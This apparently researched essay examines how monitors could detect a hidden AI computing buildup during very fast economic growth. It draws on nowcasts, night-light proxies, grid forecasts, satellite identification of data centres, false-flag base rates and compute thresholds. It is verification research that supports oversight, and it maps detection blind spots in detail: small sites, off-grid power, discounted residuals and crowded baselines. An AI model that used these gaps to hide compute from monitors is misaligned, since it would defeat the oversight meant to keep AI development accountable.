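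Before each data release, the model predicts the figure. Forecasters call the actual figure minus the prediction "news", and the nowcast moves by the news multiplied by the series' weight. On 7 July 2023, for example, disappointing trade data and manufacturing surveys lowered the estimate by 0.6 percentage points, according to Liberty Street Economics, the bank's research blog. For the first quarter of 2023, the nowcast ended at 1.9%. The first official figure was 1.1%, which statisticians later raised to 2.0%.

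A hidden buildup would appear, if at all, in the residuals, e. A complex that draws power but hires few people and sells nothing to households would raise one or two series and leave the rest unchanged. The model treats such a movement as specific to those series. Monitors should therefore study the residuals, which matter much less to someone forecasting growth.

A nowcast predicts the official figure, which depends largely on what firms report. If a plant's owner reports nothing, the two numbers can agree perfectly while both omit the plant, and better modelling cannot fix this. A nowcast can still give monitors an up-to-date baseline to compare with something physical, such as electricity use.

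### What a few months' delay costs

In an economy growing by 3% a year, the present level is only 0.7% above a figure that is one quarter old. The gap is 9% at 40% annual growth and 19% in an economy that doubles every year.

In practice, the delay is often longer. The first official estimate of US output for the second quarter of 2020 appeared on 30 July, about 75 days after the middle of that quarter. It remained the newest quarterly figure until 29 October, 166 days after the same midpoint. With those delays, an economy growing by 40% a year would be 7% larger than the latest figure on the day it was published and 17% larger by the time the next one arrived. For an economy that doubled every year, the gaps would be 15% and 37%.

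Monitors can remove most of the gap by carrying an old figure forward at the growth rate they expect, but any error in that rate remains. With the earlier forecast of 40%, give or take 5 points, a three-month-old figure is still off by about 0.9%, and a six-month-old figure by 1.8%. By comparison, the 5 GW complex in the electricity example made up 1% of the load.

Revisions to official output estimates add to this difficulty. The first estimate for the last quarter of 2008 was that US output had shrunk at an annual rate of 3.8%. The third estimate was 6.3%, which lowered the level of output by about 0.6%. This was the deepest quarter of a recession, when early estimates were based on the least information. Explosive growth would create a similar problem every quarter, because many of the newest plants would belong to firms that statisticians had not yet added to their surveys.

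### Growth that depends on the choice of prices

To calculate total output, statisticians use prices to add up things as different as chips and haircuts. The choice of which year's prices to use has little effect on the total unless relative prices change a lot, as they do in an economy where machines make some goods much cheaper.

A hypothetical economy produces $20 billion of computing and $80 billion of everything else. Over a year, the quantity of computing rises 2.5-fold while its price halves, and everything else grows by 5% at unchanged prices. Total output grows by 34% measured at the old prices and by 21% at the new ones. The Fisher index, which the US national accounts use, takes a geometric average of the two measures and gives 27%. All three calculations are valid, but their results differ by up to 13 percentage points.

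To keep prices current, statistical offices compare each year with the one before and multiply the results into a chain, which can drift. Suppose an economy makes 10 chips and 10 meals a year at $1 each. The next year, a glut halves the price of chips and buyers take 20. A year later, both price and quantity return to where they were. If each comparison uses the earlier year's prices, output first grows by 50% and then falls by 25%, so the chain ends 12.5% above its starting point even though the economy is back where it began. The Fisher index avoids the drift in this case, but it can still drift over longer and less regular price swings.

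Counting physical output avoids much of this, but a baseline forecast that starts from official growth figures still inherits the problem.

### What the pandemic did to the New York nowcast

The COVID-19 pandemic pushed US data so far outside their usual range that the New York Fed suspended its nowcast in September 2021. It resumed publication two years later with a rebuilt model (New York Fed, 2023). The new model lets trend growth and the usual size of shocks change over time, and it can treat a single extreme reading as an outlier. It is estimated on all data since 1985, whereas the old model used only the latest 15 years. It also has an extra factor that operates only from March to September 2020.

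Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed what the new model would have estimated in each quarter since 2006. Before the pandemic, the last estimate before the official release had a mean squared error of 1.3, a typical miss of about 1.1 percentage points of annual growth. From late 2020 to early 2023, the mean squared error was 7.7, a typical miss of about 2.8 points, even though growth had returned to single digits. More data also helped much less in the later period. Over the last two months before the official release, the mean squared error fell only from 8.0 to 7.7, compared with a fall from 2.2 to 1.3 before the pandemic.

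The nowcast did far worse in the second quarter of 2020, which these averages leave out. The estimate was still slightly positive at the start of April. When the April employment figures arrived in early May, it dropped to an annual rate of −143.1%, an impossible figure, since no economy can shrink by more than 100%. It later recovered to about −36%, against a first official figure of −32.9%. The model's final 68% probability band was 2.8 points wide, so the official figure fell well outside it. In the next quarter, the final nowcast was 24.9%, with a band 2.7 points wide, and the official figure was 33.1%. Monitors who set their alarm thresholds from such bands would have had far more false alarms than planned.

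Even these results probably overstate the method's performance, because the special pandemic factor switches on in March 2020 and off after September, dates nobody could have known in advance.

The repairs also help forecasters more than monitors. When one series keeps producing large errors, the new model raises its estimate of the noise in that series and gives less weight to the next surprise. This prevents overreaction to bad data. But a hidden complex that kept growing could produce the same run of errors in electricity or construction figures, and the model would gradually discount the evidence.

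### Ireland in 2015

Ireland's official growth rate once rose far outside its normal range with very little change in domestic activity. Fox News (2016) reported that the Central Statistics Office (CSO) first estimated 2015 growth at 7.8%, then raised the estimate to 26.3% four months later. The CSO's *Ireland’s Economic Growth Figures* (2016) compares this with much more ordinary increases of 2.6% in employment, 4.5% in household consumption and 8.2% in the volume of retail sales.

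Multinational groups had moved entire balance sheets, mostly patents and other intellectual property, to Ireland. According to the CSO, this added €300 billion to the country's capital stock. The moves also changed which country's accounts included the production. When a company in Ireland owns the materials and the patent and pays a foreign plant to make the product, the sale is an Irish export and the plant's fee is an Irish import. Ireland's trade surplus rose from €35 billion to €80 billion in a year, largely because of such contracts. GDP is therefore a poor guide to where industrial capacity is, since it can include output from machines in another country.

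The statisticians knew which firms were responsible. According to a minister's answer in the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament (2016), a special unit collects data directly from the largest groups, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, verified the 2015 results. But the CSO refused to name the firms, citing confidentiality, eolas Magazine reports, so outsiders could not subtract the relocated assets and see what remained. A foreign monitor would have had to either see the company returns or trust the CSO's account.

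The remedy was a new measure, modified gross national income. It starts from the income of Irish residents, then removes the profits of companies that had merely moved their headquarters to Ireland and the depreciation of leased aircraft and imported intellectual property. At current prices, it rose by 8.6% in 2015, while GDP rose by 34%. The CSO's adjustment for intellectual property grew by €25 billion and its adjustment for aircraft by less than €1 billion, although press reports had also blamed aircraft leasing for the jump in GDP. Government debt was 77% of GDP and 125% of the modified measure.

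The CSO first published the measure in July 2017, eighteen months after the end of the year in question, and widened the adjustment for intellectual property a year later. An economy growing by 40% a year would become two-thirds larger during an eighteen-month delay. Employment and retail sales figures had shown within a day that the 26.3% was misleading, so monitors would do better to track several simple indicators than to wait for a corrected total.

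### Guyana's two growth rates

Growth in Guyana, a country of about a million people, comes from physical production. Offshore oil production began at the end of 2019, and the IMF's *Guyana* (2025) puts average growth from 2022 to 2024 at 47% a year, the highest in the world and enough to more than triple the economy in three years.

Official reports give separate growth rates for Guyana's oil and non-oil economies because a single rate would describe the country badly. In 2024 oil output grew by nearly 58% and everything else by just over 13%, according to the IMF statement in Newsroom's *Guyana’s economic outlook favourable, Gov’t committed to prudent policies* (2025). The Guyana High Commission in South Africa's *Guyana leads in economic growth amid expanding oil, infrastructure boom* gives the 2022 deficit as 5.1% of GDP or 11.7% of non-oil GDP, and a later one as 7.3% or 21%. Dividing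 the first figure in each pair by the second shows that the non-oil share of GDP fell from about 44% to 35%.

Separating oil from non-oil output gives monitors a smaller baseline. An undeclared activity worth 1% of Guyana's whole output is worth nearly 3% of its non-oil output, where growth is also slower and easier to forecast. The separation works because the oil comes from a handful of large, well-documented production vessels. Each is big enough to distort national statistics. The World Bank reports that the arrival of one vessel raised import payments by more than half. Someone watching total imports would have seen a very large anomaly that a simple inquiry could have explained.

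An automated economy would be much harder to split this way. In Binder's model every industry grows equally fast, so there is no slower-growing part to separate out. Even in Guyana the split is imperfect, because oil revenue helps pay for public construction, which speeds up the non-oil economy. Total growth is also still hard to forecast, because the rate in any year depends heavily on when the next vessel starts pumping oil. The IMF projects growth of 16.2% for 2026, about a third of the earlier average.

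### Electricity, freight and light

All these figures rely on what governments and firms choose to report. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then a provincial party secretary and later China's premier, reportedly told American diplomats that he relied on electricity use, rail freight and bank lending rather than the official GDP figures. Electricity and freight figures are harder to invent than a growth rate because they measure physical activity. But their relationship to output shifts as an economy changes. A country that moves from steel to software needs less power per dollar of output, and rail freight can fall simply because goods have moved to lorries.

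Night-time light measured by satellite is a proxy for GDP that needs no cooperation from the country observed. Economists compared it with the national accounts of 188 countries from 1992 to 2008 and found that a 1% rise in light went with a rise of about 0.28% in GDP. In the 128 countries with electricity data, a 1% rise in electricity use went with almost exactly the same rise in GDP as a 1% rise in light, and predicted GDP about as well. Using both improved the prediction only slightly.

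After a correction for noise in the brightness readings, 1% of true growth in low- and middle-income countries brings about 1.15% more light. The elasticity of 0.28 would suggest that light grows three or four times as fast as output, but it is too low because noise in a predictor pulls its estimated effect towards zero.

The noise limits what the lights can reveal. Over periods of about thirteen years, the variance of true growth across these countries was 0.054 and the variance of the error in light growth was 0.128, both in logarithms. The best estimate of growth from light alone then has a typical error of

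√[0.054 × 0.128 / (1.15² × 0.054 + 0.128)] ≈ 0.19

which is about 20% of a country's output. Combining lights with the official accounts of countries that have weak statistics reduces the error to about 14%. Both results assume that 90% of the variation in growth reported by countries with better statistics is genuine.

The table converts each error into the smallest hidden activity that would stand out by two standard deviations. For the nowcast, it divides the annual growth rate by four to get the error in one quarter's output.

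| Method | Typical error, as a share of output | Smallest activity that stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Nowcast, 2006 to 2019 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Nowcast, late 2020 to early 2023 | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Three-month-old figure carried forward at 40% growth, give or take 5 points | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Lights combined with weak official accounts, over thirteen years | 14% | 31% |
| Lights alone, over thirteen years | 20% | 45% |

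The first three rows show errors against official figures, so they apply only to activity that leaves some trace in reported data. Even that activity must be large to stand out from the errors. All US investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks came to 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A hidden programme a tenth of that size would equal 0.14% of GDP, about half the nowcast's typical error in its calmest years.

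Lights are better for checking whether governments report growth honestly on average. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, used data from 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and found that the same increase in light goes with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. In the Becker Friedman Institute's example, true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. The gap persists after accounting for economic structure and level of development, which makes it less likely that autocracies just use light differently, and it is wider where governments have more reason to exaggerate. The estimate is an average over many countries and years, so it cannot show that any particular country overstated its growth.

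Monitors who forecast the legitimate electricity load from official output would overestimate it if the government exaggerated growth. If a government reported 13.5% growth when the true figure was 10%, the forecast load would be about 3% too high after a year. A hidden complex drawing 1% of the load would then not show up as excess demand. It is unknown whether the 35% exaggeration would hold at much higher growth rates.

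Both physical proxies also miss some activity in the industries that monitors would care about most. Data centres use a lot of power but need little outdoor lighting. The electricity data in the comparison with lights leave out small off-grid generators, and off-grid power is growing. The Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) projects that by 2028 data centres' own gas generation will use substantial amounts of fuel that official power statistics miss. Satellite sensors also have an upper limit, so they cannot detect further growth in the brightest city centres.

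Lights are far more revealing over a small area than over a whole country. The satellites recorded no visible light around Ilakaka in Madagascar from 1992 to 1998. Then prospectors found sapphires and rubies, and over the next five years a lit town appeared, while a neighbouring town showed no such growth. Ilakaka's growth would have been almost impossible to notice in Madagascar's national total.

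### Construction schedules as a forecast

Applications for grid connections come before construction, so monitors could use them to detect legitimate growth earlier than with any measure of output. Their value depends on how closely projects follow their schedules. Texas has unusually good evidence, because its grid operator, ERCOT, compared requests with what customers later drew. Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel (2025), in *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes*, report that large loads due to start between 2022 and 2024 came into service about 220 days late on average. The data centres among them drew 49.8% of the power they requested.

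If scheduled capacity were growing by 40% a year, a 220-day delay would leave actual capacity 18% below schedule. If it were doubling every year, the shortfall would be 34%. ERCOT began to assume a delay of 180 days. Monitors could make a similar correction for the average delay but not for differences between projects, and Vegas and colleagues give only averages.

Evidence from the industry is harder to use. A paper by the Oxford Smith School and Marex, a commodities broker that funds the research, estimates that 35% to 50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule. SemiAnalysis, a commercial research firm, disputes the claim that half of US data centres due in 2026 are late, and attributes some of the reported delays to unrealistic announcements by inexperienced developers.

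Plans can also change faster than construction. Texas utilities expected 30 GW of data centre growth by 2030 in their 2024 forecast and 78 GW in their 2025 forecast. Much of the increase came from loads with no signed contract, only a letter from a utility officer.

By 2026 the uncertainty had grown further. Reuters' *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth* (2026) gives a base forecast in which peak demand rises from 98 GW in 2026 to 111 GW in 2032, or about 2% a year. Adding the large and medium loads that utilities had reported raises the 2032 peak to 368 GW, which means growth of 25% a year. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered regulators two ways to adjust the higher number. The first was to scale down the requests according to how many earlier projects had started on time. The second, which ERCOT preferred, was to use a separate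 forecast with criteria that the industry had examined more closely, though it would not be final until August. Until someone settles which loads are real, the range for legitimate demand in 2032 is 256 GW wide, about fifty times the size of a hidden 5 GW complex.

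## Flagging individual sites from satellites and power records

A hidden 5 GW complex would be too small to show up in a national forecast, but it would be hard to miss in satellite images. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI has recorded, an Amazon site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, holds computing equipment that draws just over 1 GW. Monitors can therefore look for the complex itself, instead of its effect on a national total, by comparing the site's heat, power lines and machinery with its surroundings.

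### Finding and measuring a site

Epoch AI's public hub, launched as the Frontier Data Centers hub, covered 96 AI data centres in late November 2026. Together they have 15.1 GW of capacity for computing equipment, or 19.6 GW with cooling and other overheads. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the search for a site usually starts with a text, such as a company announcement, news story or social media post. The researchers first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, from the New York Times. In satellite images of Madison County, they then found a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings that matched an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana. They find other sites by accident, and came across one Amazon site and one Microsoft site while looking for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio.

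From above, a data hall looks much like a warehouse or a factory, so researchers identify it by a combination of three features. Cooling units with fans stand on the roof or around the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, form a row beside the building. A substation, which in the United States is typically a grey slab covered in electrical equipment, connects the site to the grid. Permits add detail that images lack. Backup generators normally need an air quality permit, and the application gives their number and capacity.

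Cooling is the best guide to size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans, and apply a model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products:

power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow stated in a permit converts to almost exactly the same figure.

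Epoch AI has a true value for cooling capacity at only two sites, and its estimates were nearly perfect at both. Where it could compare the model with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, the results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. This range somewhat understates the model's error, because the researchers had tuned the model on the same reference data. More generally, they expect an estimate of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Product specifications allow errors of up to a factor of two, and mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause larger ones. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

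A factor of 1.4 is a much larger error than the 2% in the national electricity example, but it scales with the size of the site, not the economy. If monitors estimate an undeclared site at 100 MW, the true figure is probably between 70 and 140 MW, and the site deserves a visit either way. That range stays the same however many other sites are built. The error matters more when monitors want to know whether a site has grown beyond its declared size, since an extra 100 MW at a site declared at 300 MW would be within the margin of error.

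### Known sites and unknown ones

When Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub opened in November 2025, it covered 13 US sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents. This was about 15% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* explained that this was the share Epoch AI had located, so about 85% had not been located.

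By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its map covered 46% of the world's computing stock, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. If that stock grew 2.6-fold over the year, in line with Epoch AI's latest growth figure, the computing on the map grew about eightfold, or between fivefold and fourteenfold given the coverage range. A small research group using public sources thus increased the share it could track even while the industry was growing very fast.

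This is encouraging, but the researchers had a public trail to follow for most of the sites. The remaining 54% is not evidence of hiding, because Epoch AI starts with the largest sites, leaves out most of those that opened before 2024, and expects to miss many below 100 MW. Even ordinary commercial projects can be hard to trace. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by the energy project tracker Cleanview, describes a search for future US sites. No public list of these sites exists, and developers often use obscure holding companies for as long as they can.

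Satellite images are much better for checking a known site than for finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) compares images of two data centres with public statements about them. Its author had also worked on Epoch AI's hub, so the two projects are not fully independent.

The first case is a 100 MW data centre at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows disturbed soil. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. A few cheap images would have given monitors a more accurate schedule than the company's own. But an image from May 2024, before the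 announcement, shows only some storage units and two fenced construction yards. Nothing in it suggests a data centre, and a fast-growing economy would have thousands of similar plots.

The second case is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's method gave a range of 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although the company's permits covered only 15. Residents complained, and xAI began removing the extra turbines.

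According to the Federation of American Scientists study, it may not be feasible to identify even very large data centres without already knowing where they are, because the buildings can look too generic. Commercial images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so imaging a million square kilometres once would cost at least $15 million. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images that show cleared land and new roofs, but their pixels are 10 metres wide. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires pixels of about 30 centimetres.

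Heat may be a better clue for a wide search. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers ordinary images unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. It also notes that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips run constantly. Thermal images have so far been too coarse for much of this work, but in March 2026 SatVu launched a satellite that can resolve heat to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects that to be sharp enough to show useful features of buildings.

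### How small a site monitors can detect

Every method works less well on smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the limits of each. The table gives its findings for three sizes of facility, along with figures for US commercial buildings.

| Facility size | Visible cooling | How common such cooling is | Ordinary customers with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
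| 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Towers on 3% of buildings up to 18,500 m² and 43% of larger ones | Smelters, paper mills, chip factories |
| 1,000 (1 MW) | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers on 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 (0.1 MW) | Packaged air conditioners | On 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space | Millions of mid-size businesses |

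Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitors can detect most facilities of 10 MW or more if nobody is deliberately hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They do not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They expect the problem to grow, because better algorithms may reduce the computing needed for dangerous capabilities.

The 10 MW limit rests largely on one test of a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four misses are weak evidence of a limit, since a classifier that caught half of all small facilities would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no facilities between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might work well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge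 that a single analysis shows what is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest detectable size.

Recognising a data centre in a sample is also easier than finding one in open country. Epoch AI, which has to search for sites, expects to miss many that are ten times larger than Clymer's limit, and the Federation of American Scientists studied only sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. For researchers using public sources, the practical limit of a search is therefore probably closer to 100 MW than to 10 MW. Governments have better satellites and more analysts, but how small a site they can find is not public.

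Electricity records provide a separate check where utilities cooperate. Most commercial buildings use less power at night, whereas a data centre's load is nearly flat. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have nearly flat loads, and US officials have identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10 GW. Monitors can therefore use a flat load of 10 MW to choose a site to investigate, but not to determine what is there. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes in-person inspections of facilities whose power use looks anomalously high, since a data centre is immediately recognisable from the inside.

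### Unusual compared with what

Power use and cooling can be anomalously high only relative to other buildings. A 10 MW data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a large group of cooling towers on a building that small anomalous, because only 3% of smaller US commercial buildings have a cooling tower. If small data centres and automated factories became common, that percentage would rise and cooling towers would be a weaker clue.

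Suppose monitors check 10,000 smaller buildings and find cooling towers on 3% of them, which gives them 300 buildings to investigate. The number of buildings then grows by 40% a year for five years, and the share with cooling towers rises to 15%. The monitors now have about 8,070 buildings to investigate, 27 times as many. The number of buildings has grown by a factor of 5.4, and the share with cooling towers by a factor of 5.

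*Lens* (2026) presents a tool that finds places in satellite images similar to an example chosen by the user. It measures similarity relative to the average of the area it has indexed, so a score of 0.45 can mean different things in different areas. As data centres filled more of an area, the average would move towards them, and a new one would probably score lower. Monitors could keep an old average as a fixed reference. Scores would then stay comparable over time, but more and more legitimate buildings would get high ones.

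The comparison group is already changing quickly. *AI Data Centers Are Replacing Farms, Forests, and Desert* (Davis, 2026) summarises a Washington Post count of US hyperscale data centres, the very large sites that mostly serve cloud and AI companies. The Post counted nearly 100 in operation, 120 under construction and 460 planned. If developers built them all, the US would have almost seven times as many as now.

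### False flags among thousands of sites

More buildings would produce more false flags, even if each building's chance of being falsely flagged stayed the same. Suppose one of 10,000 large sites is hidden, and monitors use a test with a 1% false alarm rate and a 90% chance of catching the hidden site. The 9,999 ordinary sites would produce about 100 false flags, and the hidden site would produce 0.9 of a flag on average. A flag would therefore have about a 0.9% chance (0.9 / 100.9) of being correct.

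After five years of 40% annual growth, there are about 53,800 sites. The same test now produces 538 false flags, and a flagged site has a 0.17% chance of being the hidden one. To hold false flags at 100, monitors would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.19%. If the readings for ordinary and hidden sites follow bell curves of equal width, this stricter test would also lower the chance of catching the hidden site from 90% to 76%.

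| | Sites | False alarm rate | False flags | Chance of catching the hidden site | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 90% | 0.9% |
| Five years later, same test | 53,800 | 1% | 538 | 90% | 0.17% |
| Five years later, stricter test | 53,800 | 0.19% | 100 | 76% | 0.8% |

A drop from 90% to 76% is a real loss, but it is small compared with the loss in a national total, where the signal-to-noise ratio of a constant hidden load would fall by more than four-fifths over the same five years. A building's heat and power use do not shrink because others go up around it. Extra buildings only create more chances for an ordinary one to look suspicious by accident, and a slightly stricter test removes most of these false alarms. This is the best reason to watch sites individually when the economy is growing fast.

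The bell curve, however, makes monitoring look easier than it would be, because many false flags would come from smelters and cryptocurrency mines, which really do use as much power as a data centre. A stricter limit on power use would not remove these false flags, and they would multiply along with everything else in an industrial explosion. Crowding also makes it harder to assign equipment to the right building. The Federation of American Scientists notes that a substation next to a data hall may serve a different facility.

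Checking the same site repeatedly increases the chance of a false flag. *Photometric classification and out-of-taxonomy detection of ZTF transients with FLARE* (2026) measures this effect in astronomy. Its software reexamines each new light in the sky as more data arrive and flags those that fit no known type. With a nominal false alarm rate of 1% per analysis, it flagged about 10% of ordinary objects at least once within 100 days. At that rate, monitors watching 10,000 ordinary sites would falsely flag about 1,000 of them over the same period.

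Astronomers deal with this by setting the threshold according to how many false alarms they can accept per week or month, counting all the repeated looks. The threshold depends on how many new objects appear, so they have to update it when that rate changes. Analysts monitoring a fast-growing economy would have to update theirs continually.

The figure of 10,000 also assumes that a list of large sites already exists. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used map data with more than 64 million US buildings. A test with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag about 640,000 of them. According to the same study, maps and images may lack some data centres because construction is so fast, and no test can flag a building that is missing from the data.

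Adding a second test helps far more than making the first one stricter, provided the two tests tend to be wrong about different sites. Suppose monitors flag a site only if both its appearance and its electricity record look suspicious, and each test alone catches 90% of hidden sites and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. If the errors are independent, 53,800 sites produce about five false flags. The two tests together catch the hidden site 81% of the time, and a flag is correct 13% of the time, compared with 0.17% for one test alone. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two kinds of evidence as independent, which is reasonable for a warehouse or a hospital. A cryptocurrency mine could look suspicious on both tests for the same reason, so the real improvement would be smaller. An inspection settles such cases, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) expects satellite images to help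 most when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

### Can AI review the images?

AI might let monitors review images as fast as the economy adds buildings. Computing speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, since *Lens* searched 1.31 million image patches in 436 milliseconds after indexing them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI was making Chinese firms' tools for analysing satellite images, flight trackers and shipping data more powerful. Accuracy is harder to achieve than speed, and the evidence on it is mixed.

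*Infra-Bench CLS* (Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven AI models could sort infrastructure around the world into types, such as airports, data centres and power plants, using free satellite images. The best model's F-score, where 100% is perfect, was 77.6% for data centres but only 35% for power plants and 39% for transmission substations. Guthrie and colleagues attribute the low substation scores partly to the images' 10-metre pixels and partly to unreliable labels in the map data. Monitors trying to find a hidden complex through its power supply would therefore need sharper images.

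Every image in the test was centred on a known piece of infrastructure, so the scores measure how well a model can name a site that someone has already found. They don't measure how often it would raise false alarms on the farms, warehouses and car parks that a search would mostly encounter. The Federation of American Scientists still described automated detection of data centres as "primarily conceptual" in 2026. Similar searches for energy sites are further along. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) describes a worldwide map of solar and wind installations, made with additional models trained just to remove false positives.

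The best evidence that automated review can overcome the base-rate problem comes from methane leaks. Růžička, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* that large leaks are so rare that even a 1% false positive rate might produce more false alarms than real plumes. In their system, an AI model looks for the shape of a gas plume in data from a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, and a second program checks whether the light from that spot is missing the wavelengths that methane absorbs. In the first three months of 2026, the system processed 7,976 images and raised 46 alerts, of which 43 were correct, one was wrong and two were uncertain.

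Even if both uncertain alerts were wrong, the false alarm rate would be about 0.04% per image, well below the 0.19% that monitors would need in the example above. The comparison is loose because one rate is per image and the other is per building. The system also keeps its rate low by reporting only the clearest cases, so it misses many smaller leaks.

When Růžička and colleagues ran the detector on two years of older images, it also found 157 plumes missing from the human reviewers' catalogue. The researchers say that reviewers tend to look where they have found leaks before, and to reject a signal if they see no infrastructure nearby. Sometimes the infrastructure was there but was newer than the reviewers' map. In an economy that doubled every year or two, maps would be out of date almost everywhere, so this mistake would become much more common.

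Methane is unusually easy to identify because it absorbs light in a distinctive pattern. For ammonia, nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide, whose patterns are less distinctive, the same approach did not work well enough to run without people. Data centres probably pose a similar problem, because their heat and electricity use resemble those of other industrial sites. Nobody has yet demonstrated a second test from orbit that is as decisive for data centres as the absorption pattern is for methane.

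People would therefore still have to examine many of the flags. NASA's analysts needed about ten minutes to reject a false alarm. At that rate, one person could clear the 538 false flags in about 92 hours, but the 640,000 from a search of all US buildings would take about 60 working years. AI could shorten both tasks considerably, but site visits are harder to speed up. If two inspectors spent a day at each of the 538 sites, the visits would take five people about a year, and every year of 40% growth would add 40% to the list of sites.

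## Fixed thresholds and what happens when the economy outgrows them

Monitors could shorten the list of sites to visit by flagging only sites or activities above a fixed threshold, an absolute quantity such as 10 megawatts. They would need no growth forecast or baseline estimate, so the errors that hid a 5 GW complex in a national total would not matter. A 100 MW site is ten times a 10 MW threshold whether the economy grows by 3% a year or by 75%.

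A fixed threshold also suits dangers whose size does not depend on the economy. A bomb takes the same amount of plutonium in a large country as in a small one, and a tonne of nerve agent is just as deadly after chemical output has doubled.

The drawback of a fixed threshold is that lawful sites grow past it too. Suppose the threshold is 10 MW, and 1,000 sites exceed it while 10,000 draw more than 1 MW. At 40% growth a year, every site could be ten times as large in just under seven years, and all 10,000 would then exceed the threshold. If one flagged site is dangerous in each case, the chance that a given flag points to it falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, so monitors learn much less from each flag.

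### AI models above a fixed line

Regulators already have this problem with AI models. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, which its developer can estimate. The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing a "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its provider. When the EU settled on that figure in 2023, four models exceeded it. A US export rule of January 2025 set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, but the government dropped the rule that May.

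Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would pass such thresholds by the end of 2028. They start with all the computing used for AI and assume that it grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical trend in training compute (6.3-fold). They assign 40% of the total to training publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They assume that each year's largest model uses between 5% and 50% of that training share.

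The last step is to divide the computing among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models in any tenfold size range received roughly ten times as much computing in total as models in the range below. Each model also needed about ten times as much, so every range held a similar number of models. Kumar and Manning assume that this pattern continues, then run the forecast 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

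| Year | Total above 10²⁵ by year's end | Total above 10²⁶ by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column looks far steadier than the others partly because it shows yearly numbers, while the others show running totals. The median forecast adds 22 models above 10²⁵ in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following three years. The number of new models per year therefore roughly doubles in three years under the fixed threshold, while it stays flat under the relative one.

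The increases follow from how model sizes are distributed. Each tenfold range near the top holds about 15 new models a year. If the largest model grows about fourfold a year, the gap between it and the fixed threshold widens by 0.6 of a tenfold step, which adds about nine models to the yearly count. This growth is much slower than exponential, but it depends on developers putting most of their extra computing into bigger models rather than more models. Factories and power plants might multiply in number as well as size, and the count above a fixed threshold would then rise much faster.

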